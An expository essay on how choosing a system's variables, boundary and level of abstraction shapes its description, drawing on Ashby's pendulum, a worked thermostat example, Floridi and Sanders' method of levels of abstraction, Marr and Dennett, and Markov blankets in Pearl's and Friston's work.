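# How the choice of boundary and level of abstraction shapes the description of a system

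## What a description of a system has to fix

In cybernetics, control theory and much of the philosophy of science, "system" commonly means a chosen set of variables together with the rule by which their values change. One physical object, such as a clock, a cell or a computer, can therefore be described as many systems, depending on which variables an analyst records, which of those count as inside the system, and how finely the analyst distinguishes their values. Statements that seem to be about the object ("it has no memory", "it never changes", "it acts on its own") are often true of one of these systems but false of another. Biologists face this problem when they separate an organism from its surroundings, physicists when they replace billions of molecules with a temperature and a pressure, and artificial intelligence researchers when they ask whether a test measured a model or the software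 around it.

### Why an object is not yet a system

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things), illustrated this with a pendulum in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An experimenter draws a simple pendulum 40 cm long 30° to one side, releases it, and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and then −24°, on the other side. The experimenter then releases the pendulum from 10°, and a quarter of a second later it is at 3°. Because 10° was followed by −24° in the first run and 3° in the second, no rule that uses only the angle can predict the next reading.

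Ashby's remedy was to redefine the system, which in his words is "not a thing, but a list of variables". An experimenter picks the variables that bear on some interest already given. Pointing at the pendulum settles very little, because it has endlessly many properties, including its mass, temperature, electric conductivity, crystalline structure, film of moisture and bacterial contamination. The list can be changed, and here it helps to add the angular velocity, because the bob was already swinging as it passed 10° in the first run but started from rest in the second. The two occasions were therefore never the same state. Adding the mass of the bob would not help, since it was the same both times.

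One of the exercises in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* lets a reader see the repair in numbers. Let x be a pendulum's deviation from the vertical and y its angular velocity, and let their values one second later be

x′ = (x − y)/2 and y′ = (x + y)/2.

When the pendulum starts at (10, 10), its successive deviations are 10, 0, −5, −5, −2.5, 0, 1.25. Someone who had only this series would see −5 followed once by −5 and once by −2.5, and 0 followed once by −5 and once by 1.25, and might well conclude that the pendulum was erratic. With y in the list, this ambiguity disappears, because the two occurrences of −5 are the different states (−5, 5) and (−5, 0), and each has exactly one successor.

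Searching for the missing variable is ordinary scientific work. Ashby mentions Newton's discovery of the importance of momentum and Gowland Hopkins's discovery of vitamins, before which rats on experimental diets did not behave repeatably. Sometimes the cause is just a loose screw. Sometimes the experimenter can predict only a probability. For example, the colour of the next throw of a roulette wheel is almost certainly unpredictable, but the probability of red stays at about a half.

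Ashby's earlier book, *Design for a Brain* (1952), is more explicit that the experimenter chooses the system. It defines a system as any arbitrarily selected set of variables that the experimenter lists. A variable is a measurable quantity that has a definite numerical value at every instant, and Ashby's criterion was whether a pointer on a dial could show it. An experimenter who sees two cogs enmeshed will assume that they turn together, and Ashby used dials so that the experimenter would test that relation instead of relying on past experience.

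The Principia Cybernetica Web's glossary entry *System* distinguishes an observed object, an observer's perception of it, and a model of what the observer perceives. People commonly use "system" for either the object or the perception, and those who treat the two as the same can misunderstand each other.

### The vocabulary, applied to a heated room

A room with a heater and a thermostat is enough to introduce the remaining terms. Time runs in steps of, say, ten minutes. In each step the room loses one degree to the outdoors, and the heater, when it is on, adds two. Write T for the temperature in degrees and h for the switch, with h = 1 for on and h = 0 for off. The temperature at the next step is then

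T′ = T − 1 + 2h,

and the thermostat sets h = 1 if T is below 20 and h = 0 otherwise.

T and h are variables, quantities that can take different values. An observable is a variable with a stated set of possible values and a stated feature of the world that it stands for. T becomes an observable once someone specifies that it is the air temperature at the thermostat, in whole degrees. A level of abstraction is the finite set of observables an analyst uses to describe a system. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has formally defined this notion. A state is the set of values that the system's variables have at one moment. The transition rule gives the next state from the present one and any outside influence. Ashby's method for finding the rule is to write each variable's next value as a function of the current values of all the variables.

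The boundary divides the variables into those of the system and those of its environment. *Design for a Brain* defines an organism's environment functionally, as the variables whose changes affect the organism and the variables that the organism's behaviour changes. Ashby accepted that, under this definition, the boundary need not follow the skin. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, the arm may count as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with.

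An input is a variable through which the environment affects the system, and an output is a variable through which the system affects the environment. In an equation, inputs appear only on the right-hand side. For the heater and the room, T appears on both sides and h only on the right, so T is the state and h is the input. Ashby thought it essential to distinguish a change in a system's state from a change in its way of behaving. The room's state changes when T goes from 20 to 19, while its way of behaving changes when h goes from 0 to 1, from cooling by one degree a step to warming by one.

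An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which is different from observing that the variable has that value. While the thermostat works undisturbed, h = 1 implies that the room is below 20. If someone tapes the switch down, h = 1 no longer implies anything about the temperature, and the room warms at every step, to 21, 22 and higher, because the tape overrides the thermostat's rule.

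An intervention also needs somebody or something outside the boundary to make it. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, granted in a public lecture, *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (1996), that in a model of the entire universe "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since the model then includes the manipulator (reproduced in Quotables, 2018, from the epilogue of his book *Causality*). Talk of cause and effect therefore presupposes a boundary. Ashby had earlier remarked that an experimenter temporarily couples himself to the system under study.

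The terms "policy" and "reward" come from the study of agents that learn. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A reward is a number that scores each step, and a learning procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total. The thermostat's rule has the form of a policy, whether or not a thermostat counts as an agent. The equations contain no reward, but an analyst can add one, such as the negative of the temperature's distance from 20 degrees, which is 0 at 20 degrees and −1 at 19. The reward is then another variable, and the analyst has to state what computes it and which side of the boundary it is on.

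### One room, several systems

If we draw the boundary around the thermostat alone, T becomes the input and h the output. The rule "on below 20, off otherwise" describes the whole system. The system has no memory, so at 20 degrees the switch is off whether the room has been warming for an hour or cooling all night.

Drawing the boundary around the heater and the room, by contrast, gives a system with memory, because the present temperature depends on switch settings from hours ago. The input is h, and after n steps the temperature equals the starting temperature, minus n, plus twice the number of steps for which the heater was on.

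If the boundary includes the thermostat, heater and room, the switch no longer receives or delivers anything across it. Substituting the thermostat's rule into the equation gives T′ = T + 1 when T is below 20, and T′ = T − 1 when T is 20 or more. This system has no input, and it oscillates. Starting from 17, the readings are 17, 18, 19, 20, 19, 20, and they continue to alternate between 19 and 20. This is an example of a general result in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. When a rule sends each of a finite number of states to exactly one next state, applying it repeatedly always leads to either a state that no longer changes or a cycle.

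Neither part oscillates on its own. A thermostat facing a constant temperature does not oscillate, and a room with a fixed switch only warms or only cools. Ashby stressed that the behaviour of the parts does not determine the behaviour of the whole until one also specifies how they are joined. If an electrician crosses the wires, so that the thermostat's "on" turns the heater off and its "off" turns the heater on, the same parts make a room that, according to the equations, cools without limit from 19 and heats without limit from 20.

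The claim that the system has no input also depends on the weather staying constant. The 1 in the equation stands for heat lost to the outdoors, and if the weather can vary, this loss becomes an input c, giving T′ = T − c + 2h. On a night when c is 3, the room loses heat faster than the heater can replace it, and the temperature falls from 20 to 17, 16 and then 15. In general, a system has no input only if everything outside its boundary either stays constant or has no effect on it.

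So far only the boundary has changed. Here it stays around the whole installation, and what the analyst records varies. The table shows the same run, starting from 20 degrees, through four observables.

| Observable | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in degrees | 20 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Switch | off | on | off | on | off |
| Is the temperature between 18 and 21 degrees? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
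| Completed steps of heating | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the only observable is whether the temperature lies between 18 and 21 degrees, nothing changes in this run. If the analyst records the temperature itself, the system returns to the same state every second step. If the analyst also records the count of heating steps, the system never returns to an earlier state. The same room can be described as unchanging, periodic or never repeating without contradiction, because each of these is a property of a different system.

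The example involves three choices, and an analyst can change any one without changing the others. Adding the heating count changed the observables. Moving the line from the thermostat to the whole installation changed the boundary but not how temperature and switch were described. Recording whether the temperature was within a band, instead of recording it in whole degrees, changed the fineness of the same observable. The observables and their fineness together make up the level of abstraction. The boundary is a separate choice, so people who agree on a level can still disagree about the boundary.

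### What the choices leave to the facts

Once the analyst has chosen the observables, the boundary and the level of detail, whether a description is true depends on how the room behaves, not on the analyst's preferences. For this installation, "from 20 the temperature falls to 19" is true and "from 20 it rises to 21" is false.

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby wrote that the experimenter's right to select variables arbitrarily "cannot be waived". But he called the field of the system, meaning all the paths it follows when released from every possible starting state, "wholly objective", because it depends only on the values the experimenter observes and the operations they perform.

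Ashby also gave two tests for a system. It is regular if it always follows the same path when released from the same starting state, and absolute if it follows the same path from a given state however it got there. If we record only the pendulum's angle and always release the bob from rest, this one-variable system is regular, because every release from 10° goes the same way. It is not absolute, because the bob moves differently when it passes through 10° in mid-swing. Ashby proposed treating absolute systems as the natural ones, as a working hypothesis that only use could confirm.

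The room's yes-or-no band gives a different result under the same test. When the room starts at 25 degrees, the answers are no, no, no, no, yes. A "no" is sometimes followed by another "no" and sometimes by a "yes", and the answer alone isn't enough to determine which comes next. The claim that nothing ever changes is therefore true of runs that begin inside the band but false of the room in general, even for an analyst who looks only at the band.

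Some disputes disappear once people specify what they are describing. If one person says the heating has no memory and another says it has one, both may be right, because the first may mean the thermostat and the second the heated room. If they mean the same variables, boundary and level of detail, at least one of them is wrong, and measuring the temperature over time should show which.

### The order of work

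An analyst does best to state the question first, because the best list of variables depends on it. The band is detailed enough for a tenant who wants to know whether the pipes will freeze. An engineer who wants to know when the switch will wear out needs the switch itself among the observables, since it flips at every step of a run in which the band never changes.

The analyst next lists the observables, giving the possible values of each and the feature of the world it stands for, and then sets the boundary, which determines what counts as input and what has to be held constant. To test the description, the analyst starts the system from several states, brings it to the same state by different routes, and checks whether the same thing follows each time. If it does not, the analyst revises the list of observables, as Ashby did with the pendulum, or moves the boundary to include a variable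 that was affecting the system from outside.

Concepts such as "agent", "goal" and "control" can be applied only after the system has been specified. Keeping the room near 20 degrees, for example, involves more than the thermostat. The thermostat by itself has a rule for acting but no temperature of its own to keep. The whole installation has a temperature, which returns to 20 after someone leaves a window open, but with the variables listed it has no input to respond to and no output to act through. Anyone asking whether "it" is an agent has to choose one of these systems first.

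## Choosing what to observe and stating the level

Ashby found the right list of variables by trial and correction. Luciano Floridi and the Oxford computer scientist J. W. Sanders added a way to write the list down precisely enough that two people can tell whether they are using the same one. They developed this method, called the method of levels of abstraction, while trying to define what an agent is. Part of it comes from software engineering, where programmers describe a complicated system in layers and have to show that a more detailed layer still does what a less detailed one specifies. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives the definitions, and *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (Floridi, 2008) defends them against other ideas of what a level is.

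### From a variable to a level

The procedure starts with a typed variable, which is a name and the set of values it can take. This set is the variable's type, and choosing it means deciding what to record about the subject. For a traffic light in Rome, the type {red, amber, green} is enough for most purposes, although it leaves out the light's brightness, its height and how long it has shown its present colour. In Oxford, red and amber come on together for part of the cycle, so the type also needs the value red-amber. Some phrases sound like variables but have no consistent type. Floridi's example, based on a paradox of Bertrand Russell's, is the beautician who depilates exactly those people who do not depilate themselves. She would depilate herself if and only if she did not.

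An observable is a typed variable together with a statement of the feature of the world it stands for. Floridi imagines Peter in Oxford and Ann in Rome, who both use a variable h, with the rational numbers as its type, for people's heights. Peter measures in feet and Ann in metres, so the same person gets two different values, and they have different observables despite using the same typed variable. The value of an observable can also be a whole curve, such as one a wine merchant uses to describe a wine's quality in each year of its life.

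Floridi describes several levels of abstraction (finite, non-empty sets of observables) for the same wine. A taster records bouquet, colour, sweetness and acidity; a buyer records maker, region, vintage and price; and whoever runs the cellar needs the serving temperature, the decanting time and the quantity left. Neither the taster nor the buyer could do their job using only the other's observables.

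The analyst then states which combinations of values can occur. Floridi and Sanders define behaviour as a predicate, a condition that each combination of values either satisfies or fails. Four traffic lights at a junction, each red, amber or green, have 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and the predicate for a working junction excludes all four being green. For Peter's heights, the predicate is 0 < h < 9. The heated room's rule, T′ = T − 1 + 2h, is also a predicate if the next temperature, T′, counts as an observable.

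Scientists who work with continuous quantities usually describe behaviour with differential equations, which Floridi treats as a special case of a predicate. They can rely on a small change in one quantity having a small, calculable effect. This may fail when an observable has only finitely many values, because changing one value can alter everything else, as when someone mistypes one character of a password. The analyst then has to state the allowed combinations of values directly. The analyst describes the behaviour exactly at a simple level and then moves to more detailed levels, rather than approximating it ever more closely at one level.

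### Chess with half the board missing

Floridi and Sanders use chess to show the effect of a poor choice of observables. A spectator can see which file each piece is on (files are the columns that run from one player to the other) but not how far up the board it is. A knight moves one or two files to the left or right, a bishop looks like a rook moving along a rank (a row), and a rook moving along its own file seems to stay still. Sometimes a piece that arrives on a file captures an enemy piece there and sometimes it doesn't, and the spectator can't see why. This "files-chess" looks almost random, although both players are following the rules.

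As with Ashby's pendulum, the missing information is in another observable. A second spectator who sees only the ranks finds the game equally puzzling, but the two can reconstruct it by combining their records, because a piece's file and rank together determine its square.

Pooling the records works only if the spectators can tell individual pieces apart. Suppose they recognise only each piece's kind and colour. The first sees one white rook on file a and another on file h, and the second sees one on rank 1 and another on rank 4. The rooks could be on a1 and h4, or on a4 and h1, and the two records fit both positions. If each piece has a label that both spectators can read, they can match the entries in one record to those in the other and resolve the ambiguity.

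Joining the views also lets us state rules that neither spectator could state alone, such as that two pieces may share a file or a rank, but not both. The first spectator, who sees only the files, can work out at most that no file ever holds more than eight pieces.

### Relating one level to another

Floridi and Sanders define a gradient of abstractions as a finite set of levels, each with its predicate, together with a relation between each pair of levels that links values at one to values at the other. They distinguish disjoint gradients, whose levels share no observables, as with the files and the ranks, from nested gradients, in which each level refines the one before it. In a nested gradient, each fine value corresponds to exactly one coarse value, and each coarse value corresponds to at least one fine value. An analyst can turn a disjoint gradient into a nested one, for example by observing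 the files alone at the first level and the files and ranks together at the second.

The traffic light gives a nested gradient. The coarse level has one observable, colour, of type {red, amber, green}. Someone who wants to build the light needs the wavelength instead, so the fine level has one observable, w, whose type is the positive real numbers. Suppose that red covers 620 to 750 nanometres, amber 585 to 600 and green 495 to 570. The predicate at the fine level is then

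(620 ≤ w ≤ 750) or (585 ≤ w ≤ 600) or (495 ≤ w ≤ 570),

and the relation between the levels pairs each colour with the wavelengths in its band. A lamp at 630 nanometres translates to red, and so does one at 700. The translation cannot be run backwards, because "red" does not determine a wavelength. For the Oxford light, a single wavelength isn't enough even at the fine level, since two lamps are lit at once. The builder there needs an observable for each lamp.

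The predicates at the two levels also have to agree. Let p be the coarse predicate, q the fine one, and R(a, c) the relation that holds when the coarse value a corresponds to the fine value c. The consistency condition is

q(c) ⇒ ∃a (R(a, c) ∧ p(a)).

Every value that the fine description permits must correspond to a value that the coarse description permits. If an official states that the light never shows amber, but the builder's specification permits 590 nanometres, which is amber, the condition fails and one of them has to change their description. The condition holds if the official permits all three colours.

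Read literally, the formula would rule out disjoint gradients. Floridi and Sanders define the relation between disjoint levels as empty, so no a satisfies R(a, c), and the fine predicate could permit nothing. The condition makes sense only for levels that share something. The files and the ranks share nothing, so they cannot contradict each other until somebody joins them.

In *The Minimal Levels of Abstraction in the History of Modern Computing*, Gobbo and Benini restate Floridi's account of levels of abstraction in category theory, a branch of mathematics about mappings that preserve structure, and use it to describe how operators, programmers and users relate to computers. According to *Central Themes and Open Questions in the Philosophy of Computer Science* (2025), Giuseppe Primiero defines a computational system as a hierarchy of Floridi's levels, including a functional specification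 and a design specification.

### What stating the level achieves

Once the level is explicit, an analyst can see which questions can be answered from it. In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi applies this to the imitation game that Alan Turing described in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, labelled X and Y, and has to say which is which. (In Turing's test for thinking, a machine takes the man's place.) One level records only whether the interrogator was right. Over repeated games, this shows how often interrogators fail but not what misled them. A second level records whom the interrogator took X and Y to be, and a third records the questions and replies. An analyst can work out who X and Y were by combining the first two levels, but not from either alone. For example, if the interrogator named X as the man and was wrong, X was the woman.

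People who object that Turing's test leaves out creativity or embodiment are asking for different observables. Floridi advises writing these down so that others can compare the variant tests. He contrasts his view of abstraction with that of Colburn and Shute, who describe mathematicians as neglecting information and computer scientists as hiding it. Floridi prefers to speak of selecting information, because whoever designs a level of abstraction decides what will be observable.

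Stating the level also exposes arguments that change level halfway through. Suppose an engineer replaces a 625-nanometre red lamp with a 640-nanometre one. Someone might reason that the signal is the same as before, that its wavelength is part of the signal, and that the wavelength must therefore be the same too. The first premise is true if the signal is described by colour, the second is true if it is described by wavelength, and the conclusion is false. The same mistake is harder to spot in arguments about software, where a learning program can seem adaptive to a user who sees only its responses and merely rule-following to someone who reads its code.

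Stating the level also shows what a theorist is committed to. A theorist who chooses {red, amber, green} accepts that lights of the Roman kind exist and excludes the Oxford kind. If the theorist then asserts a particular sequence of colours, that is a claim about a particular light. Floridi and Sanders compare the first step to choosing a type of car and the second to buying one.

Floridi's most ambitious application of levels of abstraction is to Immanuel Kant's antinomies, pairs of opposed claims that both seem provable. One pair consists of the claim that the world has a beginning in time and a limit in space, and the claim that it has neither. Another consists of the claim that everything is made of indivisible parts, and the claim that everything is infinitely divisible. Floridi agrees with Kant that all four claims are untenable. He argues that time, space and granularity are features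 of the level at which someone investigates the world, so it is a mistake to ask about them apart from any level.

This goes further than the definitions support. They separate a variable's type, which the analyst chooses, from the behaviour, which depends on the world. An analyst can choose a type for dates that extends back without limit and still find that nothing happened before a certain date. The choice of type makes it possible to ask whether there was a beginning, but it does not answer the question or give any reason to think that both answers are wrong. The method does show that anyone who asks must specify what would count as a date.

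### Emergence as a broken prediction

Scientists and philosophers speak of emergence when a complex system does something that a simpler account of it gave no reason to expect. For a nested gradient of two levels, Floridi and Sanders define a behaviour at the fine level as emergent if its translation into the coarse level fails to satisfy the coarse predicate. They think emergence usually arises because the fine level includes a mechanism that the coarse level leaves out, often deliberately, for simplicity.

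In their sponge cake example, someone who records only the amounts of the ingredients cannot account for the cake's texture, which has surprised many novice cooks. Including the aerating effect of the bicarbonate of soda as an observable explains the texture. To fit the formal definition, the coarse level, which records only the amounts, also needs texture as an observable and a predicate stating that these ingredients make a dense cake. A light cake violates that predicate.

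Their other main example, the fairness of a coin, does not fit. At the coarse level, the only observable is the result of one toss, heads or tails. The fine level includes the number of tosses and the list of results, so an analyst can calculate frequencies and judge whether the coin is fair. Floridi and Sanders call fairness emergent at the fine level. But if the coin comes down heads 90 times out of 100, each result, translated back to the coarse level, is still heads or tails, and the coarse predicate permits both. An analyst cannot express fairness in terms of a single toss, but this does not make the coarse description false.

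The definition of emergence also conflicts with the consistency condition. In a nested gradient, each fine value has exactly one coarse translation, and the condition requires the translation of every permitted fine value to satisfy the coarse predicate. An emergent behaviour is a permitted fine value whose translation fails that predicate, so no nested gradient that meets the condition can contain one. The simplest repair is to drop the condition when looking for emergence and treat the coarse predicate as a hypothesis that the fine description may refute.

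The repaired definition is coherent but very broad. Suppose a tenant describes the heated room only by whether its temperature is between 18 and 21 degrees, and adds the predicate that it always is. If the room starts one day at 25 degrees, that temperature counts as an emergent behaviour, though most people would just say that the tenant was wrong. The definition also runs only from coarse to fine, whereas many standard cases of emergence run from fine to coarse. Floridi himself mentions one, the appearance of thermodynamics in large physical systems. The individual quantum processes are reversible, yet entropy increases when someone observes the whole system, so the regularity appears at the coarse level.

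### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

Long before Floridi, the vision scientist David Marr made levels a standard idea in the study of the mind. His book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels for describing any device that processes information. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it uses to turn one into the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

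Marr illustrated his levels of analysis with a cash register, an example that the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarises for students. The computational account is the theory of addition, which includes the facts that adding zero changes nothing and that the order of the items does not affect the total. The algorithm is to add the least significant digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The implementation is wires and transistors. Many algorithms can compute the same sum, and many machines can run the same algorithm, so someone who knows only that a register adds correctly cannot tell how it does so.

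The philosopher Daniel Dennett's three stances are ways of explaining what something does. In Floridi's summary, a person who takes the physical stance considers how the thing is built. From the design stance, the person considers the principles that any design for the same task would have to follow. From the intentional stance, the person treats the thing as if it were a rational agent trying to succeed at the task. A repairer who takes the physical stance towards a thermostat might trace the current through the switch. Someone who takes the design stance only needs to know that the thermostat turns the heater on below 20 degrees. Someone who takes the intentional stance would explain that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "thinks" it is colder.

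Floridi argues that both schemes, along with a similar one by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, conflate levels of abstraction, organisation and explanation. A level of abstraction is a set of observables that an analyst chooses. A level of organisation is a layer that supposedly exists in the object itself, regardless of who describes it. A level of explanation reflects what somebody needs to know, which can differ between a teacher and a student looking at the same exam question. In a software package, the items on the user's screen form a level of abstraction, the program's architecture is a level of organisation, and the manual's instructions for the user belong to a level of explanation.

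Floridi objects that Marr, Pylyshyn and Dennett privilege explanation and so hide their assumptions about what exists. He reconstructs their reasoning as "this is the right level of analysis because that is the right" level of organisation, with no argument for why that organisation is right. He proposes writing each scheme as a gradient with three levels of abstraction and openly defending the choice of each.

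Marr's writings give this charge mixed support. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) lists four nearly independent levels, because it separates the mechanisms that an algorithm uses from the hardware that realises them. *Representing Visual Information* uses only two. If the levels were layers in the brain, these different totals would need explaining, and Floridi is right that the number depends on a choice. But the changes also suggest that Marr was sorting questions rather than layers. In 1976 he wrote that the problem to be solved determines the nature of a computation, while the mechanisms depend on the available hardware. This is a claim about where to look for each kind of answer, and it does not require addition to exist as a layer above the transistors.

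The charge fits Dennett less well. A person can treat a thermostat as if it were rational without asserting that it is, and Floridi's own summary includes the "as if". Floridi would need a further argument to show that anyone who uses the intentional stance successfully must also believe in a corresponding layer of organisation, and he does not give one. He also offers no passage in which Marr or Dennett reasons in the way he describes.

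### What the formal part leaves unsaid

The computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen has argued that Floridi's levels also need annotations. An annotation is a note, attached to a level but outside its formal definition, that specifies the perspective from which to read the level. In van Leeuwen's view, annotations convey a level's meaning, clarify how it relates to other levels, and reconcile Floridi's method with other approaches to abstraction. He applied the extended method to abstract machines, the idealised computers of theoretical computer science, and found an example with an unbounded number of levels, whereas Floridi's gradients contain only finitely many.

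Peter and Ann's heights show why the formal part is not enough. The predicate 0 < h < 9 is sensible if h is in feet. If Ann copies it into her records, which are in metres, the same predicate permits a person 8 metres tall. Checking the type or the predicate would not reveal the mistake.

Floridi can answer that he already requires more than symbols, because an observable includes a statement of what it represents. He warns that a reader would not know where to apply a level made up of uninterpreted variables x, y and z. He also concedes that this interpretation stays informal. The disagreement about units and features of the world is therefore mostly about where to put this information and how strictly to write it.

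Van Leeuwen's proposal is more convincing for information about the level as a whole. An example is the predicate that the four lights at a junction are never all green. A traffic engineer may mean it as a report of what the lights do, or as a requirement that the installation has to meet. If all four turn green, the report is false, but the requirement still stands and the installation has violated it. Both readings use the same observables, interpretations and predicate. Floridi covers the difference with an aside, that the lights cannot all be green "assuming they work properly", and an annotation would be the natural place for that assumption.

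### Does the method lead to relativism?

Floridi accepts that some levels cannot be translated into one another. The buyer's record of a wine, for example, cannot be derived from the taster's. Since every description also depends on a level the analyst chooses, this may seem to imply that any description is as good as any other. The philosopher Donald Davidson had argued that the idea of an untranslatable conceptual scheme that traps a community of speakers makes no sense. Floridi answers that levels differ from such schemes because one person can use several, swap some observables for others, or combine two sets of observables into a larger one.

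He replies to the charge of relativism that people can compare and rank levels by how well they cohere with other levels, how fully they use the same data, and how well they meet the analyst's initial requirements for explanation and prediction. He adds two checks from software engineering. Validation tests whether a gradient achieves its purpose, and verification checks whether each step in its development meets the requirements set by earlier steps. He compares a gradient to a crossword, in which interlocking answers may not be the ones the setter intended, but the interlocking rules out most alternatives.

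Coherence is a weaker standard than the comparison suggests. Floridi describes the consistency conditions on a gradient as "in general quite weak" in one place, but elsewhere calls the condition in the gradient's definition "a remarkably strong one". The first description is more accurate. A coarse predicate that permits every combination of values is consistent with any finer description, because nothing the fine level permits could violate it. For example, a description of the junction that permits all 81 combinations, including the one with four greens, would pass the test. The test rejects coarse descriptions that exclude too much, but not those that exclude too little. It also does not ensure that a coarse description can predict anything. The heated room's yes-or-no band, where one answer does not always determine the next, is still consistent with the temperature in degrees if the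 predicate permits both answers.

Comparing levels by how well they account for the same data helps only where the levels share data. Floridi himself holds that the choice of level determines in advance which data an analyst can consider. Two spectators who watch the same chess game, one tracking files and the other squares, must account for the same moves, and the second does so better. The taster and the buyer share almost no data, so this standard is of little use in comparing their levels.

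The reply's remaining point, fitness for purpose, does refute the claim that anything goes. Suppose two people want to predict which chess moves will result in a capture. The one who records only files will fail repeatedly, while the one who records squares will at least know which captures are possible. Neither can change this by preferring a different level. Brenner (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction; Levels of Reality*, argues that levels in reality, each with its own laws, can give Floridi's levels of abstraction a firmer foundation. Floridi declines to go that far and holds that a gradient yields models, not a view of a system's intrinsic nature. Ranking the two chess records requires neither position, only the fact that captures depend on ranks as well as files.

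The reply does not settle disputes about purpose. Suppose one group of residents describes a junction by how long drivers wait, and another by how many pedestrians are injured. Both levels may be coherent, rest on good records and allow the predictions each group wants, yet lead to different timings for the lights. If the groups state their levels, they can see that they do not disagree about any measurement. They still have to decide how much extra waiting is acceptable to prevent an injury, which neither set of observables can determine.

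## Deciding what is inside the system

An analyst who has chosen the observables still has to decide which of them belong to the system. Someone who records an animal's nerve signals, its limb movements and the air temperature could place the boundary at the skin or around the brain. *Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2014) starts from Ashby's black box, a system that observers can probe only from outside, and adds the requirement that observers obey the same laws as everything else. Under these assumptions, a theorist can move the boundary between observer and observed without changing how the world behaves.

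If so, the behaviour of the world as a whole gives no reason to prefer one boundary to another, and the choice has to depend on how the boundary helps describe the system. One approach is to look for a few variables that account for all the statistical dependence between two regions and draw the boundary there. The other is to start from someone's options and treat whatever else affects the outcome as the environment.

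### Screening off

Two variables are independent if knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if this holds for anyone who already knows the third. In symbols, x and y are conditionally independent given b when

P(x, y | b) = P(x | b) P(y | b).

A Markov blanket is a set of variables b that makes the inside and the outside conditionally independent.

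Suppose that a bit outside is 0 or 1 with equal probability, that a sensor copies it correctly 90% of the time, and that an inner state copies the sensor correctly 90% of the time. The inner state matches the outside bit when both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is

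1 + 0.82 log₂ 0.82 + 0.18 log₂ 0.18 ≈ 0.32 bits.

In 1,000 cases where the sensor reads 1, the outside bit is 1 in about 900, and the inner state is also 1 in about 810 of those. The outside bit is 0 in the other 100 cases, and the inner state is 1 in about 90 of them. The inner state is therefore 1 about 90% of the time whether the outside bit is 1 or 0, so anyone who knows the sensor reading learns nothing more about the inner state by looking outside. Inside and outside share no information once the sensor reading is known, which makes the sensor a Markov blanket between them.

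An analyst who leaves the sensor off the list of variables will find that the inside and the outside share 0.32 bits, but will have nothing to condition on. That list contains no blanket, although the apparatus is the same. Recording the sensor inaccurately causes a milder problem. If the analyst has only a log that matches the sensor 90% of the time, the inside and the outside still share about 0.09 bits after conditioning on the log.

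Adding a variable can also do harm. Two fair coins tossed separately are independent, but someone who knows whether they match can work out one coin by seeing the other. Conditioning on whether they match therefore creates a full bit of dependence. Statisticians call a variable like this, which two others jointly influence, a collider.

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the ones that depend directly on it. A variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. A neighbour, John, phones the owner when he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and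 sometimes phones when it is silent. The blanket of John's call is the alarm and his tinnitus. The blanket of movement is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because the alarm is a collider, meaning that movement and the surge can both cause it. Once the owner knows that the alarm rang, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

Pearl used "Markov blanket" for any set of variables that screens a variable off from all the others and "Markov boundary" for the smallest such set, but many later writers use the two terms interchangeably.

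A Markov blanket lets an analyst ignore a system's interior. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), two objects with different interiors but the same boundary statistics interact with their environment in the same way. A mechanical and an electronic thermostat could be equivalent in this sense. The equivalence depends on the environment, because thermostats that behave differently only in a hard frost are interchangeable in a room that never freezes.

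### Blankets as borders in the world

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave Markov blankets a much larger role. According to his free energy principle, a system that stays distinct from its surroundings can be treated as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory states, and the blanket keeps it distinct. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which external states influence directly, and active states, which typically influence external states.

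Friston's "Life as we know it" (2013) presents a simulated "primordial soup" of particles that move through a viscous fluid and affect one another only at short range. Friston prevented a third of the particles from exerting electrochemical force on the others, ran the simulation, and recorded which particles electrochemically affected which at the end. He treated the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states and found their Markov blanket by tracing their parents, their children and the children's other parents. In space, the blanket particles surround the internal ones much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

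Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this mixes two ideas. They call a blanket in a statistical model a Pearl blanket, and a blanket that supposedly exists in the world, as a border between an organism and its surroundings, a Friston blanket. Moving from the first to the second in the simulation depends on the modeller's choices. Friston counted electrochemical influences as connections but not the Newtonian forces that were also in the simulation, and a different threshold for what counts as a connection would have given a different table. It is also unsurprising that the particles connected to a cluster lie around it, since the simulation had only short-range forces.

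Their second example is the knee-jerk reflex. The spinal neurons that make the leg kick may fire because a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon or because the patient decides to kick. If we take the motor command from the patient's brain as the inside, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is the child's other parent. The hammer therefore belongs to the patient's blanket, although nobody would normally count it as part of the patient or their senses.

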